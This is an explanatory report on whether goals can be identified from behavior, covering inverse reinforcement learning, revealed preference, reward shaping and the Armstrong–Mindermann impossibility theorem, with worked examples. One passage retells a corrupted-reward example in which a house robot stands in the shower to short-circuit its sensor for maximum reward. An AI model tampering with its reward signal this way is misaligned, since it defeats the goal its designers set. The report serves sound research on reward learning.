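# Whether Goals Can Be Identified from Behavior, and What Formal Definitions Contributed to the Answer

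## Goals, behavior and what it means to identify one from the other

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers mostly have to infer people's goals from their behavior. Suppose a person watches television on weekday evenings and exercises at weekends. One observer concludes that the person prefers television after a day's work, while another concludes that the person would rather exercise every day but lacks the willpower on weekdays. Both accounts fit all the recorded behavior, but the person would need help only if the second were true, and might then welcome a lock on the television.

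Similar cases recur in the literature. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still be wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the problems caused by faulty models of agents, describe Alice, who keeps putting off a tedious paper, and ask whether she doesn't care about it or is procrastinating. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, give an example from economics in which people who file their taxes just before the deadline may be procrastinating, or may have sensibly waited for a day when filing would be less of a burden.

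Rawat and Rust (2026) describe two research fields that infer goals from behavior in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Econometricians infer preferences from choices to predict how people would respond to, say, a car tax that no government has tried. Machine learning researchers call the same exercise inverse reinforcement learning, and usually use it to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

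The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why a machine might need to infer a person's goal rather than just predict their behavior. A perfect predictor of the person on the sofa will, if it acts on its predictions, sit down on the sofa too. A machine that is supposed to do better than the person needs to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, so the model of error is, in his words, "the main affair".

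### One week, written down formally

A decision process consists of states, actions and transitions. In the television case, a state is the day of the week and whether the person exercised the day before. The actions are watching television and exercising. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Here the next state is certain, because Tuesday follows Monday whatever the person does, and Tuesday's state includes whether they exercised on Monday.

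A policy is the full rule for what the agent does in each state. This person's policy is television from Monday to Friday and exercise on Saturday and Sunday, whether or not there was exercise the day before. That already goes beyond any diary. The person never exercises on a Monday, so no diary contains a Tuesday after exercise, but the policy covers it. (Real people waver, and Rawat and Rust therefore let a policy assign probabilities to actions. Econometricians tend to explain the wavering by supposing that the person sees something the observer misses, such as rain.)

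A reward function represents a goal formally by assigning a number to each state and action. Suppose that exercise takes 5 points of effort on a weekday and 3 at the weekend, that it brings a benefit the next day, and that television counts as zero. Two candidate goals set the benefit at 4 points and 6 points. Exercise is worth the effort only at weekends under the first goal, and every day under the second.

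Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single reward, such as 7, has meaning only through the preferences among policies that the whole reward function induces. Some goals are also hard to express as rewards. For example, someone may want to exercise on exactly two days a week, no matter which. Rewards for single days cannot express this goal unless the state includes a count of the days exercised, because whatever makes a second day of exercise attractive also makes a third attractive. Abel and Ho treat such limits as limits of reward functions, which are one of several languages for describing goals. Reward functions remain the standard language, and the arguments about identifying goals mostly use them.

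Between the reward function and the policy stands the planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It holds all of the agent's rationality and bias. A rational planner returns the policy with the highest expected total reward. A present-biased planner shrinks everything that lies after today. Heidhues and Strack write the value of a course of action, seen from day *t*, as

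u(t) + β · [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

where u(t) is the reward on day t, δ is ordinary patience and β, if it is below 1, is the extra weight on the present. Set δ to 1 and β to 0.7. For a person with a benefit of 6, tomorrow's benefit then weighs 4.2 tonight. That is less than the weekday effort of 5 and more than the weekend effort of 3, so the result is television on weekdays and exercise at weekends. On Sunday, when the person thinks ahead to Monday, effort and benefit both lie in the future and shrink alike, and exercise looks like the better plan. Then Monday evening comes.

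A rational person with a benefit of 4 has the same diary without any such inner conflict:

| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational planner | television on weekdays, exercise at weekends | exercise every day |
| Present-biased planner (β = 0.7) | television every day | television on weekdays, exercise at weekends |

A decomposition of an observed policy π is a pair of a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce it, so that p(R) = π. The notation comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Two of the four pairs in the table are decompositions of the person's policy. Knowing either the planner or the benefit would be enough to work out the other.

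Regret measures what a wrong guess costs. It is the expected reward that an agent loses by following one policy instead of the best one for the true reward function:

Regret(π, R) = V(best policy for R) − V(π)

with V standing for expected total reward under R. Count each benefit together with the exercise that earned it. If the benefit is really 6, each weekday session nets 1 point and each weekend session 3, so the best week is worth 11 points. The actual week is worth 6, and the regret is 5. If the benefit is really 4, the actual week is already the best one and the regret is zero. Now let a well-meaning assistant lock the television, so that the person exercises on all seven days. With a benefit of 4 that week is worth −3 points where 2 were available, and the regret is again 5. In this example the assistant that wrongly steps in does exactly as much damage as the one that wrongly stays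 out.

### What it takes to identify a goal

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" in 1949. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022), Koopmans asked what an observer could conclude from knowing the full probability distribution that generates the data, which no finite sample can provide. A question that even this knowledge can't answer is an identification problem.

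*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability in a way that applies to almost any subject. The definition pairs each hypothesis under consideration with what an observer would see if it were true. The quantity of interest is identifiable if its values and the possible evidence match one to one, so that no two values lead to the same evidence. For example, a number is not identifiable from its square, because a square of 4 could have come from 2 or −2. If we assume that the number is not negative, the same evidence leaves only 2.

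In the television case, the hypotheses are pairs of planner and reward function, the evidence is the policy, and we want to identify only the reward function. The table lists the observed policy for two pairs with different reward functions, so the reward function is not identifiable. Assuming that people are rational rules out the lower row of the table and makes the reward function identifiable. In *identification*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call hypotheses like these two pairs observationally equivalent because they imply the same distribution for the data.

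Often the evidence narrows the candidates to a set, and the quantity is then partly identifiable. Suppose the benefit can be any number. If the planner is rational, the observed policy implies that the benefit is between 3 and 5. If the planner has β = 0.7, the range is about 4.3 to 7.1. If β can be anything above 0 and up to 1, we can conclude only that the benefit exceeds 3. Even this conclusion assumes that the person can err only by undervaluing the future.

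An observer can lack evidence for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

One obstacle to inferring goals from behavior is too little data. Someone who has looked through a person's window only once, on a Tuesday, doesn't know what that person does on Saturdays. Manski distinguishes this kind of statistical problem, which fades as observations accumulate, from an identification problem, which requires a stronger assumption or a different kind of data.

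Another is too few environments. A hundred ordinary weeks show only what the person does when the television is available. An observer could offer the person, on Sunday, a lock that will keep it off on Monday. The rational person with a benefit of 4 would refuse, while the present-biased person with a benefit of 6 would accept, but only if he or she foresaw giving in on Monday. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Beth takes a longer way to a vegetarian cafe because she knows she would stop at the donut shop on the shorter one. Her detour is the same kind of evidence as accepting the lock.

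Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this shortage experimental unidentifiability. They study an observer who can choose the environments in which the agent acts, and they assume throughout that the agent behaves optimally. They set aside a second ambiguity, which they call representational, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each changes no decision.

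The remaining shortage matters most for what follows, because more observation cannot fix it. Suppose the observer has the person's whole policy, including what the person would do about locks, detours and every other situation. Christiano's task is to find any reasonable account of what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what that human would do after any sequence of observations. He called this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the same perfect knowledge, so watching the person any longer is useless because the observer can already predict everything the person would do.

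We still don't know the planner. If the person accepts the lock, they may want to exercise and be guarding against a weak moment on Monday. Or they may want to watch television, and accepted the lock in a weak moment on Sunday, out of guilt that has passed by Monday evening. The two readings imply the same actual and hypothetical acts but differ on which act was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem about how many goals remain possible in this way when nothing is known about the agent's rationality.

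### Measuring simplicity

The obvious reply is to choose the simpler explanation, as Occam's razor recommends. Proving anything about this rule requires a measure of simplicity. The usual choice is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

If T stands for an evening of television and E for an evening of exercise, a thousand weeks of the diary make a string of 7,000 letters. A one-line program can produce it by printing TTTTTEE a thousand times, so the string's complexity is low. If the person had flipped a coin each evening, the program would almost certainly have to contain the whole string in some form. The same measure applies to a policy, a planner, a reward function, or a planner and reward function together. A simplicity prior gives shorter descriptions higher probability before any evidence is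 considered. In a common version, each additional bit of length halves the probability.

The length depends on the programming language, though. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for whichever planner and reward function one favors. But a program in one language can begin with a translator for another and then run any program in that language. The lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in the two languages therefore differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator, which is the same for every object.

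Such a constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it may matter a great deal when comparing two rival explanations of one person. If the explanations take 400 and 450 bits in one language and the translator takes 2,000, their order could reverse in the other language. The constant can be arbitrarily large, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining a "reasonable" language is an old open problem.

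### Two questions and a test

The agent may be a person or an AI model. A model's developer can record its behavior in a great many test situations and would like to know what goal, if any, it is pursuing. This report asks what the ambiguities in inferring goals from behavior imply for that search. The best-known result from formal definitions of goals and agency is a proof about what behavior cannot reveal. The report also asks whether negative results like this one are the main predictions those definitions have produced.

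This report uses "predictive work" in a strict sense because people tend to see any definition they like as fruitful. A definition does predictive work when it leads to a claim that could have turned out false, that someone made before checking it, and that informal thinking would not have reached. The check can be an experiment or a proof, since a conjecture could also turn out to be false.

Many plausible claims about the person on the sofa fall short. The claim that they will either watch television or exercise on Monday cannot be wrong. A diagnosis of weak will based on the finished diary comes too late to be a prediction. The claim that weak-willed people break their resolutions could be made in advance and turn out wrong, but everybody already knew it before planners existed.

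The arithmetic of the example does better, because it gives a testable prediction. Suppose a gym opens next door and the effort of weekday exercise drops from 5 points to 4.1. The present-biased person with a benefit of 6 should now start to exercise on weekdays, because that benefit, discounted to 4.2, exceeds the effort. The rational person with a benefit of 4 should still not exercise. An observer who had measured those quantities beforehand could make this prediction on Sunday and check it by Friday, and would probably not have reached it without the model.

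## Inferring the goals of agents assumed to be rational, from 1938

Economists have worked longer than other researchers on the case where the observer knows that the agent has a rational planner. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without appealing to unobservable utility. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the chosen basket. A consistent shopper will not reveal the opposite preference in a later purchase.

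Suppose a loaf of bread costs 1 and a cheese costs 2. A shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for 5, when two loaves and one cheese would have cost only 4. A week later the prices have swapped, and the shopper buys two loaves and one cheese, again for 5, although last week's basket would now cost only 4. The two purchases reveal opposite preferences, so no stable taste for bread and cheese can explain both.

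Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967 exactly when a utility function can explain a finite list of purchases. Roughly, the revealed preferences must not run in a circle. Put as algebra, there must be a utility U for each purchase x, and a positive number λ for the worth of one more unit of money that week, such that every pair of purchases i and j satisfies

U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i · (cost of x_j − cost of x_i, both at the prices of week i)

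If the shopper instead buys more of whichever good is cheaper, the baskets are two loaves and one cheese in the first week, and one loaf and two cheeses in the second. Each week the chosen basket costs 4, and the other would have cost 5. The inequalities then require only that neither utility exceeds the other by more than λ. The purchases pass the test, but since λ can be any positive number, the shopper may prefer either basket by any amount.

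Finite data can therefore refute the claim that a shopper maximizes some utility function, but only if the budgets are varied enough. If prices never change and the shopper only grows richer, any pattern of spending fits the claim. The data can't refute diminishing returns, because Afriat showed how to build a utility function with non-increasing returns from any numbers that satisfy the inequalities. He also had to assume that more money can always buy something better, because otherwise indifference to everything would explain any purchases.

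### A reward of zero everywhere

Engineers met the same question in control theory. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching a controller that minimizes it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the general answer for decision processes with finitely many states. As Amin and Singh restate it, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when

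(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and γ is the discount factor, called δ in the television example. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from following the policy from each state. The inequality thus requires that the agent can't gain by departing from the policy once and then returning to it.

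A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because it makes every policy optimal. Halving any solution gives another solution, as does adding two solutions together. If rewards may depend on actions, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else also fits any policy. Ng and Russell call this abundance "degeneracy" and suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They present this rule as a heuristic, and nothing in the behavior supports it, since the agent might well be nearly indifferent between policies.

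### Rewards that differ and lead to the same choices

One can exclude zero rewards by assumption, as Afriat did. A more troublesome family of alternatives turned up in research on making machines learn faster, where programmers often add extra rewards as guidance. Such additions can backfire. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination without charging it for moving away, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign each state a number Φ, its potential, and replace the reward r with

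r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The agent now collects the potential of each state it enters and pays it back on leaving. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, and the same happens at each later step. The term for the latest state shrinks toward zero as the exponent on γ grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every course of action that starts in s₀ and so can't affect the choice among them. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change of reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal choices unless one assumes more about the environment.

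An example shows what potential shaping can hide. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or go through a door to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where every step gives a reward of 0. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A for one step | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from A to B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 · (−10) − 0 = −8 |
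| Spend one step in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · (−10) + 10 = 1 |
| Total for going at once | 1 | −8 + 0.9 · 10 = 1 |
| Total for staying one step, then going | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 10 in the fourth row is the total discounted reward for staying in B forever (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...). An agent with the original reward values the trip through the door and is indifferent to being in B. An agent with the shaped reward dislikes the trip but makes it to live in B. Both go through the door immediately, and both would lose exactly 0.1 by waiting a step.

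Then someone rebuilds the door so that it leads back into A. An agent with the original reward should keep going through it, for a total of 10 points. An agent with the shaped reward would lose 8 points on each trip and only return to A, so it should stay. A machine that acted on the shaped reward when the original was correct would stay and miss out on 10 points. If it acted on the original reward when the shaped one was correct, it would keep going through the door and lose 80.

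This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds in every environment. The theorem requires the potential to be recalculated from the state the agent actually reaches, so a trip from A back to A would earn 1 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 = 1, as it did before shaping. But the observer has never seen such a trip and knows only the figure of −8 for going through the door.

Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People adapt their decisions to the rules they live under, so a pattern in their past decisions may not hold when the rules change. Either reward is enough to imitate the agent at the old door, but predicting what it will do at the new door requires the correct one.

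### What a wavering agent gives away

The choices of a perfectly rational agent reveal which action is best and little about by how much. An agent that wavers reveals more. In the standard model of noisy rationality, the probability of an action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ]

where Q(s,a) is the expected total from taking action a and then continuing as usual, V(s) is the value of being in the state, and λ sets the amount of noise. If λ is 1 and the agent goes through the door twice as often as it stays, going must be worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than staying.

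Economists and machine learning researchers derived this formula from different assumptions. Economists assumed that each action comes with a random bonus that only the agent can see, while machine learning researchers assumed that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching settings the two assumptions imply the same probabilities, so no amount of data on states and actions could show which kind of bonus an agent receives.

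The added information doesn't remove potential shaping. Shaping changes Q by the same amount for every action in a given state, and the probabilities depend only on differences. In 2002 the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that for such an agent, with known transitions and a known discount factor, this is essentially the only ambiguity left. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning and described the entire set of candidates. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then

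r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

is the one reward function for which the agent has the observed policy and the values v. The television example had 14 states, one for each day of the week with and without exercise the day before, and two actions. That makes 28 rewards to find. A wavering person's policy supplies one independent probability per state, so 14 numbers remain free.

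The formula works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so behavior from such a policy in a single environment cannot refute the assumption that the agent is noisily rational. Samuelson could detect an inconsistency in a shopper's choices only because prices had changed between purchases.

Economists usually fix the free numbers by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, often zero. John Rust's well-known study of when to replace bus engines did this for replacement, taking its cost as given. Kang calls such an assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences among the available actions. That seems right while the environment stays fixed. In the door example, however, setting the rewards for staying in A and for a step in B to zero selects the original reward, which predicts that the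 agent will keep using the rebuilt door. That prediction is wrong if the agent's reward actually comes from being in B.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from 2017, is instead designed to learn which part of the reward is shaping. According to Kang, this requires that the reward depend on the state alone, that the transitions be deterministic and connect the states well enough, and that training reach an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity remains.

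### When the ambiguity does harm

An observer doesn't always need the exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by comparing what a source of evidence can't distinguish with what an application doesn't need to distinguish. The evidence suffices if any two reward functions that would produce the same evidence would also give the same result in the application. (A separate line of work measures how far apart two reward functions are.)

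They apply the test to several kinds of evidence, assuming an unlimited amount of each. The policy of a perfectly rational agent leaves the reward more ambiguous than potential shaping alone would, because the penalty on an action the agent never takes could be tiny or enormous. The policy of a noisily rational agent leaves only potential shaping and, if rewards may depend on which state the agent reaches next, the freedom to move reward between possible next states as long as the average stays the same.

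People can also compare two stretches of behavior and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues show that a judge who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does, provided the mistakes follow the standard noise model. The frequency of the mistakes then shows how close two options are in value, while a flawless judge reveals only which one ranks higher. A ranking isn't enough to predict choices that involve chance. For example, someone who knows that a person prefers a beach holiday to a week at home, and a week at home to a rainy campsite, still can't say whether that person would risk the campsite for a chance at the beach.

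Flawless comparisons are an exception, though. Most of the other sources are good enough for working out the best policy in the environment that supplied the evidence, but not once the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward function can fit all the old evidence and still assign any expected reward to the actions whose consequences have changed. In the door example, the trip from A back to A never happened before the rebuilding, so the evidence fits a reward of 1,000 points for it as well as −8. The proof covers any evidence that one could compute from the values Q, including the complete policies of rational and noisily rational agents. It also assumes that the agent behaves exactly as the learning method supposes, which people rarely do.

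So far the observer has had the whole policy. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider one who sees only a single run of events, and measure in bits how much it reveals about the person's goal. They separate goals that induce the same behavior from behaviors that look the same from outside:

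uncertainty left about the goal = H(goal | behavior) + H(behavior | events)

H is the average uncertainty about one thing given another, and "behavior" means the person's policy. If a hundred goals produce only two behaviors, the events can provide at most one bit of information about the goal, while identifying one goal among the hundred takes about 6.6 bits.

In a simulation of 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with five possible goals and eight actions, identifying the goal required 2.32 bits of information. The observer learned 0.50 bits on average. Chance in the outcomes accounted for 1.69 of the missing bits, and goals that led to the same action accounted for only 0.14, though at least two goals did so in a third of the situations. This second loss was probably small partly because each goal was simply one of five outcomes. If a person keeps the same goal, repeated observation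 can reduce the loss from chance, but it can't distinguish goals that share a policy.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give an example in which the person always fails, because someone has rewired a device so that pursuing either of two goals produces the outcome meant for the other. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still learn as much about the person's goal from the events as before, 0.9 bits, but one who doesn't know would infer the wrong goal.

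### More environments

Goals that produce the same policy in one environment may produce different policies in another. Rebuilding the door immediately distinguishes the original reward from the shaped one, and so would making the agent less patient by lowering γ. If γ is below 8/9, the rewards from future steps in B no longer make up for the trip's penalty of 8, so the agent with the shaped reward stays in A, while the agent with the original reward still goes to B.

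Cao and colleagues prove this for noisily rational agents. An observer can determine a reward function up to an added constant from two policies for it, provided the policies come from settings with different discount factors or sufficiently different transitions. If no reward function fits both policies, the observer has refuted the assumption of a shared goal and noisy rationality, much as Samuelson could refute the consistency of a shopper. If the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

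A deadline can replace the second environment. If the agent has one step left and nothing afterwards counts, it goes through the door under the original reward and stays under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant by watching how the agent's policy changes as a known deadline approaches, provided that the reward stays the same over time and the agent's possible routes through the states are varied enough.

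An observer learns less in each environment from an agent without noise. In 2016, Amin and Singh asked how many environments an observer would need to infer such an agent's rewards, if those rewards depend only on the state. They defined two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible environment, and proved that this happens only when one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which result from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. This ambiguity is called representational. The only other kind is experimental, which can be removed by observing the agent in the right environments.

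Their procedure assumes that an experimenter can change the transitions between states at will. The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent settle in either member of each pair. The agent values the state it chooses at least as highly as the other. Discarding the states not chosen halves the candidates each time, until only the best state remains, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between remaining there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. The state's reward is then approximately 1 − α, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

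One environment can include a gamble for every state at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of one percent, about 21 experiments would be enough. The procedure cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since such an agent might happen to make the same choices. Amin and Singh set that case aside, as Afriat did.

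Amin and Singh call this all-powerful experimenter unrealistic and also study one who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and some of those paths cross square y. The agent may value only x, or it may value y a little as well. A maze in which x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four can show that the agent sometimes prefers y, and give some information about how much it values y. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, the most accurate of many methods that used a single maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They proved that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

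By 2016, the ambiguity looked manageable. No experiment could settle the choice of units or rule out an agent that wanted nothing, but observing the agent in more environments would remove the harmful part of the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presented the use of multiple tasks as a resolution of the problem. All of these proofs, however, assume that the observer knows the agent's planner, meaning how it turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption, also in 2017, and the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational the agent is remains in every environment.

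## The 2017 theorem: unknown rationality leaves every goal possible

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a simple agent in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (October 2017). The agent presses button 0 repeatedly until an outsider presses a button marked X. It then presses button 1 until the next press of X, when it switches back. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X acts on it like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. An observer with the complete program can predict every press but still can't choose among these goals.

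A general theorem followed that December in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published a revised version in 2018 as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that

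p(R) = π

To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Behavior restricts the planner only slightly more than the goal, because any planner that returns π for at least one reward function belongs to some decomposition of π. Using more environments, as Amin and Singh propose, doesn't help, since a constant planner also exists for the larger policy that covers them all.

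Opposite goals can explain the same sensible choice, even if we exclude the constant planner on the grounds that an agent with such a planner isn't pursuing anything. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker and has a full house that only two tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have reasoned that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he does hold them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. We would normally settle the matter by watching her play other hands, for example when she knew Bob's cards, but that relies on many assumptions about how people like Alice think.

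### Counting the possibilities

We can count every planner in a small version of the television example. It has two states, weekday and weekend, and two actions, television and exercise, which have no consequences beyond the day. A reward function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four state-action pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 reward functions. A policy names one action for each state, which makes 4 policies. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ = 4,294,967,296 planners.

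Now the observer learns that the person watches television on weekdays and exercises at weekends. A planner is compatible with one of the 16 reward functions if it returns this policy for that function. It can return any of the four policies for each of the other 15, so every reward function has the same number of compatible planners, 4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824. Only one of these is the constant planner from the proof, so excluding it would barely reduce the number.

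If all pairs were equally probable at the start, each reward function has a probability of 1/16 both before and after the observation. The observer has ruled out three quarters of the pairs but learned nothing about the goal. The observer has learned a little about the planner, because about 1 percent of planners (3¹⁶ of them) never return this policy and are ruled out.

An observer who knows that the person picks the activity with the higher reward, and television if there is a tie, can narrow the possible reward functions to three. Exercise at the weekend requires a weekend reward of 1 for exercise and 0 for television, while television on a weekday rules out only that combination for weekdays. If the person instead picks the activity with the lower reward, three other reward functions remain. An observer who considers the sensible planner 60 percent likely and the perverse one 40 percent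 likely can be 60 percent confident that the person prefers exercise at weekends. That 60 percent comes from the observer's initial assumption, and no behavior could change it, because every reward function that fits the sensible planner has a mirror image that fits the perverse one.

Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to David Hume's argument that statements about what is never imply what ought to be. The behavior corresponds to the "is", the reward function to the "ought", and the planner to an assumption about how the two connect. The comparison suits a machine that has to decide what to do for someone better than it suits Alice's case, because whether she was thinking about money is a question of fact, even though her policy doesn't answer that question either.

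### Half of the worst case

A machine that has watched the person may then have to act on their behalf in a new environment. Its worst-case regret is the most its policy could lose there under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this regret is always at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Choose a reward function R that makes the gap between the best and the worst policy as wide as possible, and consider its negative, −R, which turns the best policy into the worst. If the machine's policy earns V under R, it earns −V under −R. Its regrets are

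(best total under R) − V  and  (best total under −R) + V

V cancels when we add the two regrets, so their sum equals the gap between the best and worst policies. At least one of the regrets is therefore half the gap or more. By Theorem 1, both R and −R fit everything the person does, so watching the person doesn't lower this bound.

Suppose an assistant chooses between two activities for a person on each of seven evenings. Each evening, one activity is worth 1 point to the person and the other −1, but the assistant has no idea which. The best week is worth 7 points and the worst −7. An assistant that fixes a schedule in advance could fall 14 points short of the best week, because the person might prefer the other activity every evening. One that flips a coin each evening has an expected total of 0, which is 7 points short, and no assistant can guarantee a smaller expected shortfall. This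 bound covers only the worst-case reward function, however improbable, so an assistant with even modest grounds for trusting one planner over another could do much better on average.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar argument about machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. As far as the robot can tell, the shower might really be that good, and the reward for baking cakes might be the faulty one. A true reward of 0.2 that the sensor reports as 1 looks the same to the robot as a true reward of 0.8 that a different fault changes to 1. Every combination of true rewards and faults has a counterpart that produces the same observed rewards, but in which each true reward r is replaced by 1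 − r. Over t steps, the robot's true totals in the two cases add up to t, so any behavior that raises one total lowers the other.

NeurIPS published three anonymous reviews of the draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted. One reviewer thought that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, since a planner distorts the goal behind behavior much as a faulty sensor distorts the reward a robot receives. Armstrong and Mindermann's response didn't change the reviewer's mind, and the reviewer advised them to give more weight to their results on simplicity. Another reviewer pointed out that engineers usually infer rewards in order to imitate someone who performs a task well. The ambiguity is harmless for imitation, but not for the task Christiano described, doing better than the person.

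### Noise and bias

Theorem 1 concerns agents that always do the same thing in the same state, but wavering leads to a similar problem. In the standard noise model, a person choosing how to spend a single evening picks television with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k·g))

where g is the preference gap, meaning how much better television is for them than exercise, and k measures their rationality. (It is 1/λ in the earlier notation for noise.) At k = 0 the person might as well flip a coin, and as k grows they pick the better option more and more reliably. A person with a negative k tends to pick the worse one.

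Suppose the person chooses television 90 percent of the time. Then k·g = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and further observation cannot separate k from g.

| Rationality k | Preference gap g | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | A fairly consistent person who prefers television |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | A more erratic person who strongly prefers television |
| −1 | −2.2 | A person who prefers exercise and usually does the opposite |

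Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, analyze the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an irrational player with a lot at stake. They recover both the rationality and the stakes by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. If they fix it wrongly, they still recover the relative importance of the reward's features. But they assume that k is positive, which excludes the last row of the table. A related problem affects systems that learn from people's ratings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one can estimate a rater's rationality only with a calibration reward function.

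The size of the gap doesn't affect what is best for someone who lives alone. But if two people share a television, it may be fair to let the one with the stronger preference decide, and an erratic person's preferences will look weaker than they are.

As long as k is the same every evening, we can at least compare how strong the preferences are. Someone who picks television on 90 percent of weekdays and exercise on 75 percent of weekend days feels twice as strongly about the weekday choice, because the odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, and ln 9 is twice ln 3. This comparison fails if k can change between situations. For example, a person with a systematic bias may be reliable in some situations and consistently wrong in others.

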